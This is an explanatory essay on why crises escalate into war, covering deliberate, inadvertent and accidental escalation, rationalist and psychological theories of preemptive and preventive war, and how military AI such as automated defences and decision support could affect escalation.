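# Why states in crises choose war early, and whether AI makes deliberate or accidental escalation more likely

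## What counts as deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

An international crisis is a confrontation between states, short of war, in which leaders think war is dangerously likely. Scholars have argued for decades about why some crises become wars. Leaders may decide to fight, or something may go wrong, such as a misfire, a false alarm or an officer acting without orders. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, advise commanders and steer weapons, which raises the newer question of whether AI changes how crises become wars.

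People have long feared accidental war. Political scientists still dispute whether rigid mobilisation plans carried the European powers into the First World War, and Cold War officials worried that a faulty sensor or a rogue officer might set off a nuclear exchange. But *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that few wars began without the approval of political leaders, because the injured state still chooses how to respond to an incident. American leaders held back in 1962 after Soviet troops in Cuba shot down a US spy plane. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran, and Iran's mass drone and missile attack on Israel that April did not start a full-scale war either.

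Later events fit only half of that argument. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States and Israel attacked it together in February 2026. Governments ordered both attacks, as the article would suggest, but the restraint of 2024 did not last.

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear weapons, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green likewise say they know of no accidental war. They do find cases of unintended escalation, both in crises and in wars already under way. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as an accident.

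### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. The threshold, the line whose crossing counts as escalation, therefore depends on the perceptions of the people involved, and the two sides may disagree about where it lies. During NATO's 1995 bombing of the Bosnian Serb army, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one raid on air defences because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw the use of a new weapon as a major escalation. Thresholds also depend on more than the amount of damage. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed people on a scale comparable to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima that August, yet both governments treated Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

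Escalation is deliberate when a leader orders an act knowing that it escalates the conflict. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is a standard example, because the German government knew how neutral states would see it and hoped to win before their reaction mattered.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state commits the escalatory act unintentionally, through a technical malfunction, human error or incomplete control over its own forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not realise that the act crosses a line its rival has drawn. In 1950, for example, American leaders meant to send troops into North Korea but did not grasp that the advance would bring China into the war.

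An unauthorised attack counts as accidental escalation even though the officer who fires means to, because the definition depends on what the state's leaders intended. Horowitz and colleagues also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party hacks one state's weapons and uses them to attack another, so that the two states turn on each other. The third party acts deliberately, but the attack is an accident for the state whose weapons were used.

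According to the same study, accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. This claim is more plausible for crises than for wars in progress. In August 1940, for example, a few German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities systematically.

Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A government can deter deliberate escalation by making it harmful to the rival or useless. Inadvertent escalation can occur when a rival crosses a line it does not know about, so the remedy is to tell the rival where the line is. Preventing accidents requires better engineering, training and control of forces. These remedies can conflict. Keeping forces at high readiness may deter an attack, but it also gives more crews more chances to make a mistake. Gestures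 that reassure a nervous rival may also encourage a more aggressive rival to escalate.

### The act and the war

Arguments about accidental war often run two questions together: did the leaders intend the act, and did they intend the war?

A government can escalate intentionally without seeking war. In brinkmanship, it deliberately raises the risk that events will get out of control, hoping that its rival backs down first. If war comes anyway, its leaders will have chosen each step without wanting the result. A limited strike meant only as a warning can also lead to a war that the government did not want.

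An unintended act can start a war that has deep causes. Nobody knows who fired the first shot at Lexington, Massachusetts, in April 1775, and neither commander had ordered it. But the quarrel between Britain and its colonies caused the war that followed, and another incident would have been enough to start it.

A war is fully accidental only if no leader intended the opening act and no leader then decided to fight over it. Such a war is hard to imagine while people give the orders, because somebody on the injured side has to order the reply. The absence of accidental wars from the historical record proves less than it seems to, because a strict enough definition nearly guarantees it.

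A shortcut to war is a narrower kind of deliberate escalation, in which a leader orders an attack while other ways out of the crisis are still open, because waiting looks worse. Some governments decide on war first and then manufacture a crisis to justify it, making demands that they expect the rival to refuse. The term does not cover these wars, because the government never began looking for another way out.

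A state may think waiting is worse than attacking because it believes its rival is about to attack, within hours or days. An attack made for that reason is preemptive. An attack is preventive if the state wants to stop its rival from becoming stronger over months or years. The incentive to preempt depends on the first-strike advantage, which is how much better a state expects to fare by attacking first than by being attacked first.

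Governments prefer to call their attacks "preemptive" because many lawyers accept some right to forestall an imminent attack, while few accept a right to prevent a distant one. The Bush administration used the word for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Israeli officials used it for the attack on Iran in June 2025. In both cases a central stated aim was to keep a hostile government from later acquiring or using especially destructive weapons, which fits the definition of preventive war better. Scholars disagree about whether even Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, the usual textbook example, was preemptive. Whether an attack is preemptive depends on when the leaders thought the rival would attack, and the label they use in public is poor evidence of that.

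### Weapons of mass destruction

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are all called weapons of mass destruction, but they differ greatly. A chemical shell can kill the people in a trench, while a large nuclear arsenal can destroy a country. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, but nine states hold nuclear weapons and plan for their use.

Nuclear weapons also dominate the literature on escalation because they may give an advantage to the side that strikes first. A chemical or biological attack may cause terrible suffering but does little to stop a nuclear-armed rival from hitting back, while a nuclear attack on the rival's nuclear forces might prevent retaliation. The incentive to strike first therefore depends largely on whether each state has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. If both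 sides have one and know it, neither gains by attacking first even when tension is high, which strategists call crisis stability. A state that doubts its second strike has a reason to plan for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack and before it lands.

### Four invented cases

Suppose that two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis over an island that both claim.

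Suppose a crew in state A launches a conventional missile by mistake during maintenance, and it hits a barracks in state B. The escalation is accidental because A's leaders intended neither the launch nor a war. B's leaders may then accept an apology, demand compensation or bomb the launch site. If they bomb it, they escalate deliberately, so the claim that the war "began by accident" would be true of the launch but not of B's response.

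Now suppose that A has launched nothing, but B's early-warning system reports incoming nuclear missiles, and B's leader orders a nuclear launch before they can land. The launch is deliberate because the leader means to fire and knows what firing will do. But its cause is an accidental fault in a sensor or a program. It is unclear whether the leader intended war, because the leader believes that A has already begun one.

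Analysts can correctly class this war as accidental, because it would not have happened without the fault, and as deliberate, because it would not have happened without the order. The chance of such a war is the chance of a false warning multiplied by the chance that a leader who receives one will act on it. Engineers can lower the first chance. The second depends partly on how much B fears losing its weapons by waiting, and the same fear can drive a preemptive attack without a faulty sensor. Hiding B's missiles so well that B can wait without fearing their loss would therefore reduce the risk of both accidental and deliberate war. Because the two categories overlap and share a cause, a simple count of deliberate wars against accidental ones cannot show which danger is greater.

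A single conventional raid can deliberately cross one threshold of escalation and inadvertently cross a higher one. For example, A's air force attacks radars and missile launchers on B's territory that threaten A's ships. Some of the launchers turn out to carry nuclear warheads, and one of the radars feeds B's nuclear early warning system. A's leaders knew that bombing B's territory was escalation, but they did not know that B would see the raid as an attack on its nuclear forces.

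The political scientist Barry Posen described in the 1980s how this might happen in a European war. NATO attacks on Soviet air-defence radars and on missile submarines in the Arctic could have convinced Moscow that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate, and pushed it to use nuclear weapons first. B could prevent the mistake by telling A which targets to avoid, but that would reveal to an enemy, during a crisis, where B's nuclear forces are weak.

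In the last case, a mediator has arrived and talks are due to resume on Monday, but B's leaders have concluded that war with A is inevitable. Their generals advise that B's chances are better this weekend than next year, so B attacks. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misread a target. B's leaders intended both the attack and the war, and because talks were still open, the attack is a shortcut to war. It is preventive because B did not expect A to attack soon. If B's intelligence service had reported that A would strike on Sunday, the same attack would have been preemptive. If that report had been false, the case would differ from the false missile warning mainly in how long B's leaders had to check it.

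### Where AI enters

Most debate about military AI concerns the battlefield, especially which targets a machine may select and attack. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, look instead at the "war-room", where governments decide whether to fight. They consider only existing technology and leave aside machines that escape human control. They describe two ways AI can take a direct part in the decision. An automated defence detects and responds to an attack without a human deciding on each response. A decision-support system gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and leaves the final choice to them. AI also already plays an indirect part, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. Conventional weapons are relevant too because, as Horowitz and colleagues show, automating them can affect nuclear forces.

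Intelligence and early warning have used automation for decades. Most of it follows rules that experts wrote by hand, which work well in predictable settings and badly in novel ones. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data, can scan far more material than human analysts can and pick out unusual activity. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a program cannot learn the signs of a state preparing a preemptive nuclear attack, because there are no past examples to learn from, and more computing power does not change this. At best, the program can detect that something is unusual. Errors at this stage produce the false-warning case. Better sensing would make false warnings rarer and could also reassure leaders that no attack is coming.

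An early example of decision support was VRYAN, a Soviet computer program from the Cold War that was meant to show the leadership when a preemptive nuclear strike had become necessary. For current examples, Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. A human still makes the decision, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken that control. In flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it failed to flag, and followed it even when it contradicted their training. A leader who goes to war on a bad recommendation has still gone to war deliberately, so escalation caused by errors in decision support will tend to be classified as deliberate.

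It is uncertain how soon such systems will be used in these decisions. Horowitz and colleagues thought in 2019 that machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations and that cautious bureaucracies would be slow to adopt it there. Adoption has proved easier outside nuclear command. Erskine and Miller report that by the end of 2024 the AI companies Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each made agreements for the use of their models in US defence and national security. They conclude that a more direct role for AI in decisions to use force is "imminent and inevitable", though contracts for planning and analysis are only indirect evidence of that.

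Automated defence is the hardest item on the list to classify by intention. Erskine and Miller cite automatic replies to a cyberattack and autonomous aircraft or submarines that react to one another. Leaders approve a rule in advance, and a machine applies it in the crisis. If the machine malfunctions, the escalation is accidental. If it works as designed and fires on an intruder that the rival thought harmless, the result is closer to inadvertent escalation, because the leaders chose the rule without foreseeing the line it would cross. If the rival's machines fired back, the two sides could exchange several strikes before any leader had decided anything. That would be closer to a fully accidental war than any of the four invented cases, though leaders would still have to choose whether to continue once they learned of the fighting.

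AI in conventional weapons could contribute to all three kinds of escalation. Mobile missiles and submarines survive because they are hard to find and follow. Machine learning might make them easier to track, although a disarming strike would require locating nearly all of them at once. Drones that trail submarines for ordinary naval reasons could look like preparation for such a strike, much as in Posen's scenario. An uncrewed vehicle could also stray or be hacked, and the accident would be far graver if it carried nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues think automation is more likely to make a state seem better able to destroy nuclear forces than to actually improve that ability. That perception may be enough to cause deliberate escalation, because leaders who believe their missiles are exposed may feel that they cannot wait.

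## Why a leader might choose war before other options run out

War destroys lives, money and equipment that the two sides could have kept, so some peaceful settlement should leave both of them better off than fighting. Yet governments still go to war, which the political scientist James Fearon treats as the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A government may attack because it expects to gain more than it loses, but its rival also knows that war is destructive and could offer part of what the government hopes to win. An explanation therefore has to show why the rival made no such offer, or why the government did not trust it.

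Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either may instead "go to war", which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, less the $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for them than fighting, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

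This result depends on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they do not know what it is. Neither side may enjoy gambling with the survival of the state. They must also be able to divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Fearon considers these assumptions mild, though he accepts that nationalism has made territory harder to trade than it was when princes bought and sold it.

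He finds two general reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a settlement. One is that each side has private information about its own forces and resolve, and a motive to bluff. If both players in the $100 game felt certain of winning, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. A government that plans to win by surprise cannot correct its rival's overconfidence, because revealing the plan would spoil it.

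The other reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal that is better than war, but at least one would later have an incentive to break it. Commitment problems better explain why states choose war early, because they can make waiting dangerous even when the two sides agree about everything else.

### When striking first removes every settlement

Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Expecting to deal with each other again does not help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed may not live to retaliate.

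In the earlier example of states A and B, the disputed island is worth 1 to each state, and A holds a share x of it under a settlement. A wins a war with probability p1 if it strikes first and p2 if B strikes first. War costs A an amount c and B an amount d, on the same scale, so a cost of 0.15 equals 15 per cent of the island's value.

If A attacks first, it expects p1 − c. It will keep the peace only if its share x is at least that large. If B attacks first, B wins with probability 1 − p2 and expects 1 − p2 − d. B's share under the settlement is 1 − x, so B will keep the peace only if x is no greater than p2 + d. A stable settlement must lie between p1 − c and p2 + d, and there is room for one only if

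p1 − p2 ≤ c + d

The left side is the first-strike advantage, measured in chances of victory. The right side is the total cost of the war.

Suppose the costs are 0.15 each. If each side had an even chance of winning no matter who struck first, both would accept any division that gave A between 0.35 and 0.65. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 when it strikes first and 0.4 when B does, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If those chances are 0.7 and 0.3, A insists on at least 0.55 but B will let it have at most 0.45, so no division is acceptable to both.

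Even in that last case, there are better outcomes than war, such as an equal split that gives each side 0.5. A war would give the attacker 0.55 and the victim 0.15, an average of 0.35, so two governments that did not know which of them would strike first would both prefer the split. But neither can rely on it, because the other could raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.55 by attacking first.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. Leaders would have to believe that one side will always want to attack, whatever the diplomats agree. He does not find them reasoning that way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of striking first. Until then, they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. At 0.6 and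 0.4, the two governments have to agree on a figure within a band one-tenth of the island's value wide, while each hides how little it would accept.

The condition also helps to show what nuclear weapons change. The gap between p1 and p2 cannot exceed 1, so some settlement is always possible if the combined costs of war are greater than the value of the island. A nuclear exchange would do far more damage than any island is worth. But the condition depends on the costs each side expects if it attacks first, and those might be low if the attack could destroy the rival's weapons. They stay high if the rival has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive to retaliate.

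Nuclear-armed governments have worried about preemption. A settlement that would suit both sides does not help a leader who thinks the rival is about to launch its missiles.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two governments that both wanted peace could frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960), which describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is about to, and so on without end.

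Schelling built a model to test whether rational calculation alone could make a small suspicion grow as it passes back and forth between two sides, and found that it could not. In the model, each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness or by mistake.

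If that probability is 0.2 for each side, a government that holds back expects 0.64 and one that attacks expects 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 0.8 for each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point is 0.5. When both probabilities are below it, each government can see that the other has too little reason to attack in self-defence, so worrying about the other's fears gives neither a reason to attack. If even one side's probability is above it, the other attacks as a precaution, and the first, expecting this, attacks too, which makes war certain.

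Schelling found two ways fear could reinforce itself. One is plain nervousness. A frightened man is more likely to shoot, which frightens the man facing him.

The other applies even when governments are rational. Any warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given level of spending, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will sensibly set its system to react to weaker evidence. It then misses fewer real attacks but becomes more likely to "retaliate" against a false one. This puts its rival in more danger, so the rival adjusts its own system in the same way. In this model, the probability of war rises for both because fear of deliberate attack makes accidental war more likely.

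### How sure a leader has to be

In a footnote, Schelling also gives a rule for when to strike. A government should attack when the odds that its rival will attack exceed the loss from attacking a rival that would have held back, divided by the loss from holding back when the rival attacks.

Let F be the loss from a war that the government starts, S the loss from being struck first, and P the probability it assigns to being attacked. Assume for now that continued peace costs nothing. If the government strikes, it loses F for certain. If it waits, it loses S with probability P and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is P × S. Striking is better when P × S is greater than F, which means when

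P > F/S

This agrees with Schelling's general rule, because attacking wrongly costs F and holding back wrongly costs S − F.

Suppose that S is 100. A leader whose F is 90 should strike only when more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming, while a leader whose F is 50 need only be more than 50 per cent sure. If an intelligence report left both 70 per cent sure, the first would wait and the second would attack, even if they were equally aggressive, because a first strike would achieve more for the second.

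In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) notes that if war looks likely enough, striking first may seem the least of evils, even when the retaliation would still be terrible. But he also identifies conditions under which crises remain completely stable despite a first-strike advantage, so the advantage alone does not make war likely.

B's secure second strike pushes A's threshold towards 1, because A's loss from a war it starts depends on how many of B's weapons survive A's attack. If nearly all of them survive, as they would on hidden submarines, A suffers almost as much by striking first as by being struck. F is then close to S, and A should wait unless it is almost certain that B will attack. A's own submarines restrain B in the same way, which gives A less reason to expect an attack and so lowers P. They also let A wait without losing its power to retaliate.

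University lecture notes titled *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* turn this into a measure of instability, which is the extra damage one side suffers by striking second instead of first, multiplied by the same figure for the other side. The measure is zero if either side loses nothing by waiting, because that side has no reason to preempt and the other has less reason to fear a first strike.

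Schelling thought that each navy had to search for ways to detect missile submarines but should hope that none existed. He also argued that larger arsenals could be safer than small ones. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 of its own to leave fewer than 100. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. A treaty that cut both sides to low numbers could therefore make a successful first strike easier to prepare in secret. The calculation assumes one warhead per missile, and later missiles that carried several warheads favoured the attacker.

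The F/S rule treats waiting as final, but a leader who waits an hour can usually still strike, and may have learned by then that the warning was false. The rule also leaves out what a leader can do while waiting, such as dispersing forces or telephoning the rival. A leader who has those options should demand more certainty than F/S before striking, unless the rival could destroy the means of retaliation within the hour.

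The rule also assumes that a leader loses nothing if peace holds, but backing down may bring a large loss, L. A leader who waits then loses S if the attack comes and L if it does not, so the threshold becomes (F − L)/(S − L). If S is 100 and L is 40, a leader whose F is 90 needs to be 83 per cent sure of an attack before striking, while one whose F is 50 needs to be only 17 per cent sure. Once L exceeds F, striking looks better even if there is no chance that the rival will attack.

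### A rival that is growing stronger

Peace often looks so bad to a leader because the rival is gaining strength. The usual argument for preventive war is that a state should attack while it can still win, before its rival becomes strong enough to attack it. Fearon considers this incomplete. A rising state has good reason to avoid war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer generous terms, but it cannot commit to keeping them. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will have to give way or fight from a weaker position. On this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it never expects an invasion.

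Suppose A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war against B this year but a 0.6 chance in every later year. The island yields 1 a year, and each government values next year's yield at 90 per cent of this year's, so permanent ownership is worth 10. A war costs B 1.5, and the winner keeps the island for good.

If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 1.5, or 5.5. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole island this year, worth 1. From next year, A can demand three-quarters of the island, because B would then rather keep the remaining quarter than fight. Keeping a quarter in every later year is worth 2.25 to B today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.25 to B, so it attacks. A would promise to demand less to avoid the war, but nobody can make A keep the promise.

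In general, if A's chance of victory rises from q to r, war costs B an amount k, and each government weights next year at δ compared with this year, B attacks when

δr − q > k(1 − δ)²

In the example, any rise in A's chance beyond 0.35 is enough to cause war. Such a small shift has this effect partly because, in Fearon's model, A makes all the demands, B can only accept or fight, and the whole shift happens in one step. If A's strength grew slowly, A could compensate B along the way.

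Powell (2006) sees large, rapid shifts of power as the common cause of preventive war and of preemptive war, which is driven by first-strike advantages. The rival's growth that prompts preventive war shifts the balance over years, whereas a first strike shifts it within hours.

A rising state can avert an attack by limiting or sharing the sources of its new strength. European powers in earlier centuries practiced compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain too. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept harsher terms, its rival's growth would not weaken its bargaining position, and it would have no reason to attack now.

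Fearon thinks that preventive motives have mattered more often than preemptive ones, but usually lead to war only in combination with other causes. Domestic politics may add to these motives. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* covers a debate about nuclear proliferation in which the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that military officers are especially drawn to preventive attack, and that this is most dangerous where civilians do not firmly control the armed forces. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to a state about to build far more capable AI than its rivals.

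The preventive motive explains why a government wants war within a given decade better than it explains the exact timing of an attack. A government in slow decline also needs a reason to act soon, such as a weapon that is about to enter service or a crisis that offers a pretext.

### Leaders who misjudge the choice

The leaders in these models estimate their chances and costs sensibly. Psychologists and many historians doubt that real leaders do this in a crisis, and the errors they describe affect different parts of the calculation.

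One reason is fatalism, the belief that war is coming whatever anyone does. Tierney's *The Iron Dice* (2024) is about this belief and cites Vladimir Putin's speech of 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. For a leader who is certain of war, P is 1, so any first-strike advantage is enough reason to attack, even if F is 99 and S is 100. A secure second strike therefore gives much less protection against fatalism than against ordinary fear. But fatalists rarely predict when war will come. A leader who expects war within twenty years may still gain from nineteen years of peace, and the rival may change in that time. Fatalism leads to an early attack only when the leader also believes that fighting later would be worse.

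Leaders also make errors because of what they need to believe. Fearon cites Richard Ned Lebow's *Between Peace and War* (1981) for the point that emotional commitments can bias military estimates. The book describes leaders in crises who felt they could not back down and then persuaded themselves that the rival would. Better intelligence may not correct this kind of error, because the leader has a reason to dismiss bad news.

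Fearon offers some evidence for this view, although his own theory is about rational leaders. If a rival unexpectedly refuses to give way, a rational leader should sometimes conclude that the rival is stronger than expected. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case of a leader doing so in any international crisis. Leaders often revised their view of the rival's will to fight, but not of their own chances of winning. RSIS (2023), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, says more broadly that governments systematically overestimate their own power.

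Belief in a quick victory affects F. A leader who thinks wars usually bring heavy losses may still believe that this particular plan will keep them low. Wright (2025), in a report for a Pentagon advisory office, observes that planners often expect a war to be short. He adds that people are bad at predicting their own later decisions, because going to war reliably changes what they want. A government may plan a two-week campaign followed by talks, then find that neither side will still accept terms that both might have accepted before the fighting.

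Overconfidence can also mean consistently being too certain of one's judgements, rather than being optimistic. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, describes it this way. An official who should be 60 per cent sure that an attack is coming but feels 95 per cent sure may recommend striking if the threshold for doing so is 90 per cent. An official who is too sure that no attack is coming will recommend waiting, and may be caught unprepared.

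*The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) argues that people become more confident after they make a decision. The name refers to the river that Julius Caesar crossed to begin a civil war. While people are still choosing, they weigh their options fairly openly. Once they decide, they switch to an "implemental" mind-set and think about how to carry out the plan. They become closed to contrary information and too optimistic, and they overestimate their control over events. Leaders in this mind-set consider fewer compromises and approve riskier plans.

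If the switch in mindset happens only after a leader decides on war, the theory can explain why a late peace offer fails or why the plan grows more ambitious, but not why the leader chose war. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Crossing the Rubicon* places the switch at that point, when policymakers move from choosing among options to carrying one out. Global Observatory's summary of the theory, *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), instead places the point of no return where people come to see war as imminent. That version explains more, because a leader might stop looking for a way out before deciding anything. However, the evidence comes from psychology experiments, and a head of government has advisers, rivals and more time than a laboratory volunteer.

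### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling also explained why brinkmanship can work where an outright threat of war would fail. A threat to start a nuclear war over an island is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a threat to do something that *might* lead to nuclear war is easier to believe. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. If one says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him, but may row if he starts rocking the boat.

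The risk has to be partly outside the leader's control. If a leader says "we may retaliate, if we decide to", the rival learns that the leader might still back down. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. On one result, the box starts a war that nobody can stop. The owner switches it on and tells the rival that it will keep running until the rival complies. Schelling thought of the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a person may fall while trying not to.

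In real crises, the element of chance comes from how governments work. They act on incomplete evidence, and a decision may depend on who happens to be in the room or on an officer using delegated authority. A limited war between nuclear powers carries the same kind of risk, so a state might fight one to make its rival fear something worse, even if it expects to lose locally.

Threatening a small risk of war can also be safer than threatening certain war. If the rival has misunderstood the threat or cannot stop its own forces in time, a one-in-twenty risk still leaves a 95 percent chance of avoiding war. But avoiding war once is little evidence of how large the risk was.

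Brinkmanship has to leave the rival a way out, and a shortcut to war removes it, but brinkmanship can still lead to such a shortcut. When A raises the alert level of its forces to put pressure on B, B cannot easily tell whether A is bargaining or preparing to attack, so its estimate of P rises. A can press quite hard before B considers striking if B's threshold is 90 per cent, but much less hard if it is 50 per cent. Brinkmanship between vulnerable forces may therefore provoke a deliberate attack before either side loses control of events.

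### Fear as a reason for caution

Leaders who know that a crisis might lead to war have a good reason to avoid crises, although most of these accounts treat the fear of war as a danger.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, builds this idea into a formal model. In this model, conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because it could so easily lead to nuclear war. A model of nuclear brinkmanship summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative has a more mixed result. When the risk of nuclear war rises more sharply with the force a state uses, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence but more likely at low levels.

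Some historical evidence supports caution. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) compares European wars before and after the French Revolution. Wars from 1648 to 1789 were frequent, costly and long, and were seldom settled by a decisive battle, which suggests that defence had the advantage. Attackers seem to have had it from 1815 to 1914, when wars were rarer and shorter and decisive battles were common. The usual theory, however, predicts more war in the second period.

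Fearon argues that when attackers have the advantage, total defeat becomes more likely as well as total victory. A king who could lose only a border province might risk war often, but a government that could lose its capital would be more careful.

He calls the evidence mixed. Neighbours have fought far more often than distant states, as the usual theory predicts, and nuclear weapons have coincided with peace between the major powers. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring defence only when states deploy them to survive an attack; bombers on exposed airfields would favour the attacker. Much else changed after 1815, including great-power diplomacy, which may itself have been a response to the new danger.

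Caution also works better before a crisis than during one. If fear keeps most governments out of crises, the crises that still occur will tend to involve leaders who misjudged the danger or thought the stakes were worth it. Once in a crisis, these leaders have a reason to strike first because of the same vulnerable weapons that kept others out. Trager's result and the F/S threshold can therefore both be right. Vulnerable forces could make crises rarer but each one more dangerous, so the total risk could go up or down.

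### How to tell the explanations apart

These accounts differ in what would have prevented the war, which makes it possible to test them, at least roughly.

If the first-strike advantage ruled out every settlement, better terms would not have helped, because neither side could trust any terms. Protecting both sides' forces would have helped, even if the dispute stayed the same. If the leaders feared an imminent attack, the timing of the war should match the warnings they received, and convincing evidence that the rival was standing down should have prevented the war.

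That evidence would not reassure a leader with a preventive motive, who may accept that the rival is peaceful today. The leader's papers would be likely to mention trends over years and a closing window of opportunity, and the attack may come when the rival is doing nothing unusual.

The psychological accounts predict errors that new information does not correct. The Rubicon theory predicts, more specifically, that leaders' confidence will jump around the time of the decision without any new military facts, and that they will then reject terms they would have considered a week earlier. If fatalism is at work, leaders should describe war as inevitable even though they have no particular warning of attack.

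If leaders were using the risk of war as a threat, we would expect them to have raised that risk in steps and left the rival a way out. We would also expect most such crises to end with one side backing down, and any war to surprise both governments.

Historians can rarely apply these tests cleanly. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A pattern across many crises is therefore better evidence than a single case. A leader may also have several motives at once. In the same week, a leader may believe that the balance is turning against the country, trust a plan for a quick victory, and receive an alarming intelligence report. Each would lower the certainty the leader needs to attack or raise the leader's estimate of the danger,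 and the leader may not know which one led to the decision.

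## What past wars show about the choice to strike early

Political scientists disagree about how common early attacks are. One well-known count finds three preemptive wars in a century, while another finds that preemptive and preventive wars together make up about three in ten major wars. The two counts cover different things, and both leave out some attacks that matter a good deal for weapons of mass destruction.

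### Two ways to count

Dan Reiter's 1995 article, subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, accepts only three cases in the twentieth century, according to Betts (2003) in *Striking First*: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War, and Israel's attack on its Arab neighbours in June 1967. Reiter counts a war as preemptive only if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Betts thinks such wars are rare because leaders can seldom tell whether a rival is mobilising to attack or only out of fear. In terms of the F/S rule, this uncertainty means that leaders will not often be 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming.

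Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, reached a much higher figure with a different method. He studied the 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997 that caused more than a thousand battle casualties. He relied on two standard databases, Correlates of War and Militarized Interstate Disputes, and did not try to establish what any leader feared. The databases record which side attacked first and which side was "revisionist", meaning that it wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley treated every other state as a status quo power. He reasoned that a status quo power that attacked a revisionist did not want war but felt compelled to fight, so he counted the war as preemptive or preventive. He could not separate the two, because the databases don't record how soon the attacker expected trouble.

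| Attacker | State attacked | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Status quo power | 53 | No |
| Status quo power | Revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Status quo power | Status quo power | 2 | Probably |

The 15 clear cases make up 19 per cent of the total, or 33 per cent with the 11 doubtful ones added. To choose a number in between, Lindley compared the strength of the two sides, using an index of population, industry and military resources. Revisionists that attacked status quo powers held on average 70 per cent of the two sides' combined strength, while the attackers in the 15 clear cases held 45 per cent. Adding the 11 doubtful wars to the clear cases raised that 45 per cent average to 48 per cent, about what he would expect if eight of the 11 resembled the clear cases and three resembled ordinary aggression. His best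 estimate therefore adds eight wars to the 15, for a total of 23, or 29 per cent.

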